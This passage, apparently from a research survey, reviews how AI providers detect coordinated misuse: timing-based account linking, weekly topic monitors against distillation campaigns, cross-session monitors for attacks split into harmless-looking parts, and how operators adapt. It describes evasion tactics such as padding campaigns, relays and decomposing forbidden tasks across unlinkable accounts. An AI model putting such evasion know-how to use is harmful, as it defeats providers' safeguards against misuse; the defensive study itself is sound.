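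Either grouping alone would have raised many false alarms. Ordinary chat and file-sharing programs can communicate like a botnet, but they do not send spam. The activity monitor deliberately recorded every program that anyone downloaded, including harmless ones. Gu and colleagues report that the combination detected several real botnets with a very low false-positive rate and required no advance information about the botnets' servers or software.

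An AI provider could similarly compare groups of accounts based on payment or network data with groups based on the content of their prompts. If a lawful firm ran one project through forty accounts, those accounts would still appear together in both groupings.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, combine evidence in a different order. They first look for products whose ratings have shifted more than chance would explain, without considering who wrote the reviews. For each reviewer, they then add up the evidence from the periods in which that reviewer took part. Repeatedly taking part when ratings are distorted is suspicious, but taking part often is not suspicious by itself, since keen reviewers do so too.

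The method was tested on historical Amazon reviews with manipulation planted in them. Its ranking of accounts was scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. As the planted campaign reused its accounts more, the AUC rose from 0.500 to 0.797. In a test with several kinds of manipulation, looking for accounts that repeatedly acted together gave an AUC of at most 0.750, and adding the ratings evidence raised this to 0.874. An AI provider has no ratings to watch, but it might look for sudden rises in one kind of request and check which accounts repeatedly take part.

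### How shared software shows in the timing of requests

One program may control accounts that have different cards, addresses and prompts. Khilar tested whether a provider could detect this using only the times when each request arrived and its answer ended. The study treats each API key as one account.

Most programs that collect answers run several workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next. Separate software, the dispatcher, chooses the key for each request. If eight workers share forty keys, at most eight keys can be busy at once, and when one goes idle, a worker soon starts a request on another. Unrelated customers have no reason to time their requests around each other's in this way.

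Khilar measures this with a ratio, R. It compares how much the number of requests in progress varies for the whole group with how much it varies for each key:

R = variance of the group's total / sum of the variances of the individual keys

Unrelated keys give an R of about 1 because their activity varies independently. If workers are busy a fraction p of the time and the dispatcher picks among M keys at random, R is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With forty keys and workers that are busy 80% of the time, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. The group averages 6.4 requests in progress with a standard deviation of 1.1, compared with about 2.5 for forty equally busy but unrelated keys.

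A dispatcher that works through a list of keys in order leaves a more distinctive pattern. Keys next to each other on the list tend to be busy at the same time, because the dispatcher uses one just after the other, while keys far apart seldom overlap. Khilar's software could reconstruct the order of the list from these overlaps. An investigator might use that order to predict which account a campaign will use next.

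The times also show how many workers are running. If a group starts two requests per second and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and begin again, the group must have eight workers. In two laboratory tests, this calculation came within 0.4 of the true number for every group whose workers were always busy.

Timing is a more specific clue than client settings. Two strangers can install the same program, but requests will alternate between their keys only if one running copy, or several coordinated ones, controls both keys. A slow server can mislead some timing tests because it delays all responses at once and makes unrelated keys busy at the same moments, but it does not make their requests alternate.

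### Finding the rest of a group from a few accounts

The most useful test started with a few known members of a group. Knowing 20% of the accounts at the start is realistic, because an earlier detector that Khilar tested on prompts identified only 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts. In a group of 40 accounts, the investigator would know 8 and look for the other 32.

The software ranks every other active account by how well it fits the seed accounts, using one of three scores. The first is high if the account is busy when the seed accounts are idle, the second if its requests tend to start just after the seed accounts' answers end, and the third if it is busy at the same moments as they are. To choose a score, the software leaves out each seed account in turn and checks which score is best at finding it again, so it needs no labels beyond the seed accounts.

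Khilar ran this test with 742 keys, most of them belonging to simulated individual users, on two copies of a small language model. With a 20% seed, four of the eight kinds of group, including a lawful company, reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. With ten minutes of data, those four reached 0.82 to 0.98. The other four kinds ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 at 20 minutes.

The software detected the same four kinds of group equally well in real traffic. Khilar added artificial groups to the three hours of Chutes records, using real answer times from each hour. The software's ranking of all the accounts active in each hour separated group members from the rest with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00. Khilar fixed the code and wrote down the predictions before opening two of the three hours, so the result is unlikely to come from tuning the method to the data.

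A ranking with a high AUC can still have many wrong accounts near the top. In an earlier laboratory test with 703 keys, one group of forty had an AUC of 0.97. When Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the group contained, only 72% of those accounts belonged to the group.

False matches increase with the number of accounts. With an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a given campaign account. That is 150 accounts out of 3,000, but 15,000 out of 300,000. A few badly ranked campaign accounts may cause much of that average, so the top of the list could contain fewer unrelated accounts than the average suggests. Even so, a large provider would need to narrow the candidates first or confirm each one with a different kind of evidence.

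Khilar also tested a way for the provider to confirm a suspected link by experiment. The provider's software delays the end of a randomly chosen half of its answers by 150 milliseconds. If a worker then moves to another key, the request on that key will be late too, but only if the previous answer was delayed. The timing of an unrelated customer's requests cannot depend on which answers were delayed. The provider can shuffle the record of delays thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce such a strong correlation.

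The delayed answers produced clear echoes in several kinds of group. In each of the first two tests, none of the 50 groups of simulated individual users showed an echo that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The delays also slow honest users' software slightly, so Khilar recommends the experiment only for accounts already under suspicion.

### Searching without a seed

The Chutes records also contained groups that nobody had planted. Among all 3,014 accounts active in one hour, a search found 46 whose timing fitted a dispatcher working through a list. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If a dispatcher had assigned the requests at random, the counts would probably have ranged from about 155 to 220. When unfinished requests are included, the range was only 189 to 192. A dispatcher working through a list would produce such even counts,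 so they support the timing evidence without depending on it.

In another hour, Khilar found 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned search missed this group, and Khilar found it only by searching again among the 867 busier accounts. Both groups look like relays, services that forward other people's requests through a pool of accounts. Relays may be legitimate on a platform like Chutes.

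Equal request counts can also have an innocent explanation. In the same hour as the 56 accounts, another 16 had each completed exactly 273 requests. Each of the 16 used a different model, and all were active at the same times. Somebody was probably comparing models by sending the same prompts to each one, so a rule that treated equal counts as proof of a relay would have misclassified these accounts.

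In each of the three hours, the search failed to find the artificial groups that Khilar had planted among all the accounts. These groups were less busy than the real relays, so their pattern was fainter. Real customers also produced more background noise than simulated ones, and Khilar estimates that searching real traffic requires nearly three times as much data as the simulations suggested.

A provider with more accounts also needs more time, because more patterns arise by chance. The relay of 46 accounts took about an hour to find among 3,014 accounts. According to Khilar's formula, the time grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so finding the same relay among 300,000 would take about four days. By comparison, a classifier that reads prompts can sometimes ban an account within two hours. Some traffic patterns leave no timing mark, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out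 coordination.

These results come from small tests. The laboratory used one small model on one graphics card, and Khilar wrote all the campaigns. Khilar recorded 68 predictions in advance across the whole study, and 52 held.

The lawful company is a harder problem than the small scale of the tests, because its ten keys looked just like a campaign's. If all ten are on one bill, the provider already knows they belong together and can allow for that. The company is hard to distinguish from a campaign when the keys are in separate accounts, as they may be for an agency or a team that shares its members' logins.

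Starting from an account already linked to a campaign avoids most such companies, but only if that link is correct. Given two of the company's ten keys, the software ranked the other eight with an AUC of 1.00, higher than for any campaign. If a prompt classifier flags a security firm by mistake, timing may let the provider find the rest of the firm's accounts quickly and accurately.

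## Finding a campaign in what many accounts ask

Accounts that share no card, address or timing pattern may still belong to one campaign, and the provider may be able to detect it from their requests. It can look for groups of accounts whose requests all cover one narrow topic, as is often the case when accounts are used to collect training data. It can also look for requests that look harmless individually but together accomplish a forbidden task, such as breaking into a network.

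Bulk collection of answers and an attack split into parts need different detectors. An operator who collects solutions to 100,000 maths problems never asks for anything harmful, so a monitor that adds up signs of harm would miss the campaign. A monitor that looks for changes in the mix of topics on a large service would miss an operator who divides a break-in into a dozen parts, because there are too few requests to change the mix.

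### A weekly search for shared topics

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built a monitor that uses only the text of each request and the account that sent it. Once a week, the monitor searches for a group of accounts whose requests are unusual when taken together. Khilar also ran the timing experiments.

1. Turn each request into numbers. A small language model converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
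2. Summarise each account. The software combines the account's embeddings into a topic fingerprint. Each number in the fingerprint is a sum with one term per request. The terms for similar requests add up, while those for unrelated requests mostly cancel. A coarse version of the fingerprint picks up broad topics and a fine version picks up near-identical wording.
3. Compare with recent weeks. The software subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of ordinary requests from the previous four weeks would produce, and allows for how much ordinary requests vary. What remains is the account's departure from normal traffic. An account that asks about a popular topic no more than usual has only a small departure.
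4. Find accounts that move together. The software compares the departures of every pair of accounts and finds the strongest pattern they share. The fewest accounts that make up half of that pattern become the candidate group.
5. Score the group. The score is the logarithm of how concentrated the group's requests are at the coarse scale, minus the same logarithm at the fine scale. If requests are 60 times as concentrated as chance at the coarse scale and twice as concentrated at the fine scale, the score is log 60 − log 2, or 3.4. A group that pastes the same template all day might have 60 and 40, for a score of only 0.4.
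6. Compare the score with those from past weeks, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 99% of them.

An early version of the fourth step gave more weight to accounts with large departures, so one innocent person with a single strong interest could outweigh a whole campaign. This was especially likely when the campaign's accounts also sent ordinary messages, which made each account's departure smaller.

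Suppose a chemistry student's departure has length 10, and each of 50 campaign accounts has a departure of length 1.5. The campaign departures point in roughly the same direction, with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical. The early version in effect gives the student a score of 10², or 100, and the campaign a score of 1.5² × (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 57, so it picks the student. The final version gives every departure the same length and ignores each account's similarity to itself, so the student's score falls to zero and the campaign's is 49 × 0.5, or 24.5.

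### The test on 17 later weeks

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It identifies people only by a scrambled network address, so Khilar treated each address as an account, although several people can share an address and one person can use several. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages sent between April 2023 and April 2024, fixed every setting, and then ran it once on messages from 17 later weeks.

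In each test, 50 campaign accounts replaced 50 innocent ones. The campaign accounts sent about 1,640 messages a week in total, or 33 each, which was typical for an account that week. The plain campaign sent maths problems from a dataset made for training models, and the padded campaign sent an equal mix of these problems and ordinary messages. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised no alarm on the same accounts without it.

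The table shows how often the final version raised an alarm.

| Traffic | Samples of 64 to 252 accounts | Same samples, different embedding model | All 260 to 469 active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain campaign | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Padded campaign | 50–57% | 89% | 96% |

Two other versions caught 86 to 100% of the plain campaigns and none of the padded ones. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing in the development weeks, because no single account was unusual. Khilar also built a campaign to resemble ordinary users as closely as possible. The final version caught it at most 4% of the time, though such campaigns collected much less useful training data.

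At a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, a provider that ran the test weekly would get about one false alarm a year. But the true rate is uncertain because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the rate they aim for.

Achieving even that rate took care. When Khilar set the threshold once, using early weeks, the alarm went off in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, against a target of 1%. Shuffling accounts between weeks to simulate normal traffic also failed, because it broke up the groups of innocent accounts that should not set off the alarm. Khilar therefore based the final threshold on whole past weeks, each compared with the four weeks before it.

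A simpler method shows how much the choice of test traffic matters. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ignore which account sent each request and compare a batch of 1,500 requests with batches known to be innocent. They add the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within an innocent batch, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two. The result is close to zero if both batches contain the same mix of requests and rises when the new batch contains something different.

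This method raised false alarms on only 0.3% of innocent batches. It caught 59% of the batches in which one request in 20 was hostile, and 94% when one in ten was. But when Khilar ran the same kind of test on WildChat's development weeks, it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, against a target of 1%. Liu and colleagues had split each set of innocent requests at random, using one part as the baseline and the other for testing, so the two parts differed only by chance. Real traffic also changes from week to week, and that change can set off a false alarm.

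### Why innocent groups set the limit

Innocent users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students with the same homework deadline ask about the same few problems, and a company's scripts may send prompts from one template through several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will always find one, even when there is no campaign. To keep false alarms rare, the provider has to set a threshold that even the highest-scoring innocent group stays below in nearly every week, and the monitor will miss any campaign that scores below it.

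Khilar proves a simple version of this limit. Suppose that in 20% of weeks some innocent group sends requests indistinguishable from the campaign's. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability p must also flag that group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least 0.2 × p of weeks. If false alarms are allowed in only 1% of weeks, p can be at most 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%. A better embedding or score cannot raise this limit, because the requests are the same.

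The limit varies with the provider's customers. To measure it, Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in each real week with the strongest pattern after shuffling that week's requests among accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks, so innocent users of the same service had become more coordinated. A provider could measure this in its own logs even if it had never caught a campaign.

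A customer testing a model can look like a distiller. Khilar simulated an innocent customer sending problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems used to compare models, from three or ten accounts. An early version of the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as for distillation. Tests that covered many subjects set it off only 2 to 7% of the time. The final version flagged the ten-account GSM8K test in all 17 later weeks and the three-account test in 34% of them.

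The monitor responds to any group that shares an unusual topic, whatever the purpose. Khilar had expected the score to detect something particular to distillation, namely requests that share a topic but never repeat one another, but further experiments ruled this out. Including four rewordings of each maths problem lowered the detection rate only from 88% to 80%, and the monitor caught questions written by people more often than machine-generated ones. API customers routinely test models, which is probably rarer among WildChat users, so an API provider should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

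A campaign that differs only slightly from innocent groups may still be detectable over several weeks. If the evidence from each week is independent and the campaign continues unchanged, the best possible test takes on average about

weeks needed = ln(1 / a) / D

where a is the false-alarm rate and D measures how much the scores in campaign weeks differ from those in ordinary weeks. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, ln(1/a) is 4.6. If D is 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. That would have been soon enough to interrupt Alibaba's three-month operation, but far too late for the campaign that OpenAI stopped before the end of July.

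### When campaign accounts are rare

In the tests on the later weeks, campaign accounts made up 11 to 50% of all accounts. At the hypothetical provider, they make up 0.05%, or 5,000 of 10 million. In larger populations, where campaign accounts were 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that kept false alarms near 1% and still caught campaigns reliably.

An early version of the monitor saw its detection rate drop from 100% to zero as the campaign's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. It failed because it picked the wrong group. When Khilar skipped the search and scored the true campaign accounts, they passed the threshold in every population. The campaign was still distinctive, but the accounts in several innocent groups now moved together more strongly than the campaign's.

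Scoring up to 20 candidate groups instead of one largely solved this for plain campaigns, detecting 93 to 100% of them among as many as 10,000 accounts. But those figures again depend on thresholds chosen in hindsight. With thresholds a provider could have set in advance, false alarms rose to at least 5%.

Dividing the accounts into small samples does not help either. If the hypothetical provider split its 10 million accounts at random into 40,000 samples of 250, there would be one campaign account for every eight samples, and the monitor cannot find a group in a sample that contains only one of its members. In 352 tests with one campaign account per sample, every version of the monitor failed. A false-alarm rate of 1.9% would also produce about 760 false alarms a week.

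The method works much better when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Khilar started with 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and added the 50 accounts whose departures were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000, though Khilar knew the campaign's size in advance. Only 35 campaign accounts remained to be found, so at least 15 of the added accounts were not part of the campaign.

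Some real campaigns would be easier for such a monitor to detect than others. According to Khilar's summary of Anthropic's report, Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed prompt, and an early version of the monitor caught 94% of campaigns that put maths problems behind a fixed template. Moonshot's relay would be harder to detect because it forwarded requests written by real customers. If its accounts send the same kinds of requests in the same proportions as ordinary accounts, no monitor that uses only requests can separate them. An account that mixes many people's conversations might still look less coherent than one used by a single person, but Khilar did not test this.

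The monitor also leaves out accounts with few requests. Most of the tests included only accounts with at least ten messages in a week. The 4,000 users OpenAI counted over two days in July sent about four matching prompts each, so many of them might have fallen below that minimum.

### Remembering what one user has asked

To detect a task that has been split into harmless-looking requests, a monitor has to store earlier requests until there are enough to recognise the task. Three papers describe such monitors, and the researchers tested all three on split tasks that they treated as forbidden. Two of the monitors keep a record for each user, while the third compares requests from many accounts.

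*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a list of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts. A classifier that the researchers retrained on divided tasks scores every prompt for harm, and the highest-scoring ones go on the list. Whenever the user sends a new prompt, a language model reads the list and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system refuses all further requests. A list of the 30 latest prompts would be less useful, because a few hours of routine work could push an important one out.

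The test used simulated users who each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The harmful prompts came from biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse. The innocent ones came from questions on similar subjects that those models answer, so a monitor could not do well by flagging users based on subject matter alone.

Keeping the list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model. Brown and colleagues do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so it is hard to say how the monitor would perform in deployment. At an AUC of 0.86, about 1.4 million of the hypothetical provider's innocent accounts would, on average, rank above a given harmful one. The monitor needs one extra model call for each prompt, on top of the classifier.

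*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what the model has produced for a user and ignores what the user said about it. Experts first divide each kind of attack into the components it requires. A phishing attack, for example, might need a page that captures passwords, a convincing email and somewhere to host the page. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks which components they contain. The user's record is a list of yes-or-no entries, and an entry that becomes "yes" stays "yes". Magnet flags the user when the record contains a set share of any one attack's components.

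Prompts are ignored because a user can easily give a false explanation, such as a school project, while a working page that captures passwords is the same whatever the explanation. The record is also permanent, so hundreds of unrelated sessions cannot dilute the evidence.

In 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session alone. Isak and Dressman do not give a false-positive rate, but their other figures allow an estimate. An F1 score of 84.0% with a detection rate of 75.0% implies a precision of about 95%. They describe the test set as balanced, so if half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught 126 of 168 and wrongly flagged about six of the 168 others, a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. Because this estimate rests on so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 8%.

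Isak and Dressman also compared Magnet with a monitor that keeps only the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. They based it on a design in Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) that keeps the 50 strongest fragments of a user's history. The 20-message monitor caught 72.0% of attacks, three percentage points fewer than Magnet. That is a difference of five attacks out of about 168, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when Isak and Dressman filled the history with copies of a single session. With 25 copies, the 20-message monitor's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up most of the places, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

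Because Magnet's record is permanent, it could flag busy innocent accounts. Suppose an attack has five components, Magnet flags any account with three, and each component turns up by chance in one innocent session in 1,000. An innocent account would then have a 0.7% chance of being flagged after 100 sessions and a 74% chance after 1,000. A company that runs a chatbot for a million people could accumulate all five components within a day, each from a different person. The provider would need to keep a separate record for each end user or let entries expire, but a patient operator could wait for entries to expire between steps of an attack.

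Magnet also detects only attacks that an expert has already broken into components, so it has the same strength and weakness as a signature in network defence. Running it requires reading the model's answers once in every session.

Both monitors work only if the provider can recognise the same user each time. Isak and Dressman leave attacks spread across accounts to future work. Brown and colleagues point out that opening new accounts takes an operator time and money, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual, but the operators in Anthropic's reports evidently found these drawbacks acceptable.

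### Comparing requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that works without information about which accounts belong together. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, together with the conversation so far, for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then computes an embedding and places the request in a cluster with similar requests from any account. Each cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.

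A second judge, also a language model, reads the stored evidence if the new request is suspicious in itself but not enough to refuse outright, or if a cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a single request scoring 0.5 would pass without this review, but five similar requests with the same score would total 2.5 and trigger it. The judge is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and then allows or refuses the new request.

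The researchers hid attacks on computer-security exercises among innocent conversations from coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
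|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts gives a moderate gain of about 6 to 12 percentage points. Earlier detection may matter as much. At a false-positive rate of 4.3% and with 100 innocent conversations per harmful one, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps when accounts were compared, and after 37 with the ordinary monitor.

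These false-positive rates are too high for automatic refusals on a large service. In one example from the paper, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 innocent ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 400 innocent conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. If only one conversation in 10,000 were part of an attack, fewer than 1% of the interrupted conversations would be harmful. The rates could also be higher for security firms, because the innocent traffic came mostly from general programming and web tasks. The second judge's instructions include a warning that its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

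Some of the false alarms during development occurred because ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster too long and made later requests look worse than they were. Removing duplicates and showing the judge only the strongest evidence reduced the problem.

The system compares each new request with a summary of each cluster instead of with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. For a service with 200 million requests a day, the remaining 1% would still mean about two million calls to the second judge.

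### When strangers ask for the same parts

A cross-account monitor relies on the parts of an attack being more similar to each other than to innocent requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they aren't.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. One person might control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers might each need one part for honest work. If the requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, the provider's records are too. A monitor then can't tell the two cases apart, however much computing power it has, because any combining of the answers happens outside the provider's systems.

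Sun and colleagues calculate what protection then costs. Suppose that for every attack, innocent customers send 40 equivalent requests for the first part, 25 for the second and 10 for the third. The monitor needs to block only one part to stop the attack, so the cheapest choice is the third. It has 11 requests for that part and cannot tell which one belongs to the attacker. If it blocks them all, it stops the attack and refuses ten innocent requests. If it blocks them all half the time, it stops half of the attacks and refuses an average of five. In general,

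share of attacks that succeed = 1 − B / D

where B is the average number of innocent requests blocked per attack and D is the number of innocent requests for the least popular part. The formula assumes that the attacker makes one attempt at each part. Further attempts make matters worse for the defender.

The experiment covered 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Completing them took 365 parts, and Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same parts. They tested ten policies, including versions of the methods most similar to *Magnet*, monitors that keep a running record of what a user has obtained, and an adaptation of the clustering monitor. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of the innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or broke one of these limits. On unfamiliar kinds of task,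 at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues gave a hypothetical monitor information about who ends up with each answer, which is the one thing a provider lacks. The monitor stopped every attack without refusing any innocent requests. The missing information is therefore the link between accounts, and better analysis of the requests cannot replace it.

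This seems to contradict the results of *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, but the two experiments used different innocent traffic. In that paper, the innocent conversations were ordinary coding and web tasks, which mostly did not ask for the same things as the attacks. Sun and colleagues matched every part of an attack with at least ten innocent requests for the same thing. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between. Thousands of honest developers ask for a login page every day, but hardly any may ask for certain steps in an intrusion. A provider that knew which steps were rare among honest customers could concentrate on those.

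The provider also benefits if honest requests tend to come from established accounts and attacks from new ones. It can then be stricter with new accounts while barely affecting established ones, although honest new customers would receive most of the mistaken refusals.

*TwinGate* (2026) proposes another monitor for traffic that a provider cannot trace to users. It compares each request with earlier ones that seem to have the same aim, whoever sent them. In its experiments, a simpler system called Window Monitor flagged more than 10% of innocent requests. Sun and colleagues included TwinGate among their ten policies, and it did not meet their limits either.

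### What each monitor needs

| Monitor | Stable identity | Stored content | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | An account that lasts through the week | Topic fingerprints and past scores | An embedding for each request, then a short weekly calculation |
| Brown and colleagues | The same user across sessions | Up to 30 prompts per user | A classifier and a language model for each prompt |
| Isak and Dressman | The same user across sessions | A yes-or-no list for each user | A language model reads the answers in every session |
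| *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* | None | Suspicious conversations from many users | A monitor and an embedding for each request, and a second judge for about 1% |

The monitors that depend least on identity raise more false alarms because they have to judge unrelated accounts together. If account linking has already joined some accounts, the provider can treat them as one user and keep a single list of suspicious prompts or components for that user. But if the provider wrongly links an agency's 50 clients, their combined requests may look like an attack that none of them was planning.

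Computing time is probably the smallest obstacle. Khilar's weekly calculation took about 0.2 seconds for a few hundred accounts on one modest graphics processor, once the embeddings existed. Reading every session with a language model takes far more computing time, but a provider can use a small model or limit the reading to accounts that a faster test has flagged.

Storage differs much more. With 200 components, Magnet's record takes 25 bytes per user, or 250 megabytes for 10 million accounts. Thirty prompts of 2,000 characters each take about 60 kilobytes per user, or 600 gigabytes for the same accounts. A large provider can easily store either, but its privacy terms may not let it keep the text. Khilar's fingerprints are sums, so the provider could add each request to the total and then delete the text. But the monitor cannot distinguish a distiller from a customer testing a model, and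 an investigator who receives an alarm without the prompts may not be able to either.

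## How campaign operators adapt to detection

Most of the tests described so far used campaigns that did not react to the detector. Real operators notice when their accounts stop working and change how they behave. Retraining on recent traffic helps only partly, because operators abandon whatever behaviour the provider has learned to catch.

### Detection as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this problem as a game. A defender sorts cases into innocent and malicious, and an opponent can disguise the malicious ones at a cost. Each side tries to make its own total as large as possible:

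defender's total = sum of P(x, y) × [u(C(A(x)), y) − V]

opponent's total = sum of P(x, y) × [g(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Both sums run over all possible cases. P(x, y) is how often case x occurs with true class y, which is either innocent or malicious. A(x) is case x after any disguise, and C is the detector's verdict on it. The defender's sum adds u, the gain or loss from each verdict, and subtracts V for the measurements behind it. The opponent's sum adds the gain g and subtracts W for the disguise.

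An opponent disguises a case only if they gain more by getting it past the detector than they lose by disguising it. A spammer, for example, won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

Suppose a small AI provider has 10,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to a campaign. Each campaign account that keeps running costs the provider $300 and earns the operator $100. The provider introduces a check that catches 90 of the 100. The check also wrongly bans ten customers, at a cost of $1,000 each, and costs $5,000 to run. It prevents $27,000 of losses for $15,000, so the provider is $12,000 better off.

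The operator then finds that spending $60 per account is enough to avoid the check. Each account earns $100, so the operator spends the $60 on all 100 accounts. The check now catches nobody but still costs the provider $15,000.

Next the provider adds a second check, which costs another $5,000 and causes no further false alarms. Evading it would cost the operator an extra $50 per account, bringing the cost of evading both checks to $110 per account. Each account earns only $100, so the operator stops hiding and loses 90 accounts. The remaining ten earn $1,000. If the 100 accounts cost $20 each to open, the campaign loses money and the operator has good reason to quit.

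Once the operator quits, the provider is spending $20,000 to avoid $30,000 of losses, and its checks catch nobody. They also caught nobody while the operator was hiding successfully, so the provider can't tell from the number of bans whether its checks are working.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter, which added up the evidence from each word, missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add as many as 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that checks whether a harmless-looking email could be a disguised version of one the first filter would have caught. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

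These results generously assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not realise the filter is designed to account for the disguise. But an AI provider can only guess what an operator's disguise costs.

When the researchers ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. The spammer added words that the filter associated with legitimate mail, then dropped them once the filter had been retrained to associate them with spam. After the words had disappeared from spam, the retrained filter associated them with legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. Similarly, a provider that retires a rule because it no longer catches anyone may bring back the behaviour that the rule was deterring.

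### Where card fraud went after chip cards

Attackers can also move somewhere less well guarded. A microchip makes a payment card hard to counterfeit, but it doesn't protect payments made online or by phone with only the card number. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports how American card fraud changed as shops adopted chips.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
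| Share of in-person payments made by chip (by value) | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Card fraud in shops fell by 21% in a year, but total card fraud rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, according to a Federal Reserve summary (2018). Data from shops alone would not have shown this rise. Chips do seem to have reduced counterfeit-card fraud, which they were designed to stop, since it fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion.

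Remote fraud grew by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion. This is consistent with criminals moving online, but the figures do not track individual criminals. Even if all the lost in-person fraud moved online, it would explain only about two-thirds of the increase. Growth in online shopping may explain some of the rest, although the fraud rate on remote payments also rose.

An AI provider could miss misuse that has moved elsewhere if it measures misuse only in the product where it has just added a safeguard. It can check its other products and older models fairly easily, but it needs help from other companies to find out whether the misuse has moved to their services.

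### The market for fake accounts

An operator who loses accounts has to replace them, so the price of an account is one of the operator's costs. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, measured this price for Twitter. With the company's permission, they bought 121,027 fake accounts from 27 merchants over ten months. The median price was four cents. Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day and rarely raised prices.

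Some checks at sign-up made accounts more expensive. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without. Phone verification seemed to raise prices much more. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for about 10 cents each without it and 45 cents to $1.50 with it, though the researchers did not have permission to buy these accounts to check that they were genuine. Twitter also required a CAPTCHA when too many sign-ups came from one IP address. The merchants failed it 92% of the time but kept trying.

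The researchers then trained a classifier on how the merchants named and registered accounts. It identified several million accounts from the previous year, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of all the fake accounts these merchants had registered. Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten merchants who seemed to have the largest stocks, and 90% were already suspended on arrival. One merchant's website stopped selling Twitter accounts for a time. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879, and only 54% were suspended on arrival. Prices had not risen appreciably, and deliveries were no slower.

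The list price understates the effect. If only one account in ten works, a buyer who pays four cents per account spends 40 cents for each working one. Merchants offered to replace faulty accounts, so they may have borne some of this extra cost. Most of the increase was gone two weeks later, when 46% of accounts worked and the price per working account was just under nine cents.

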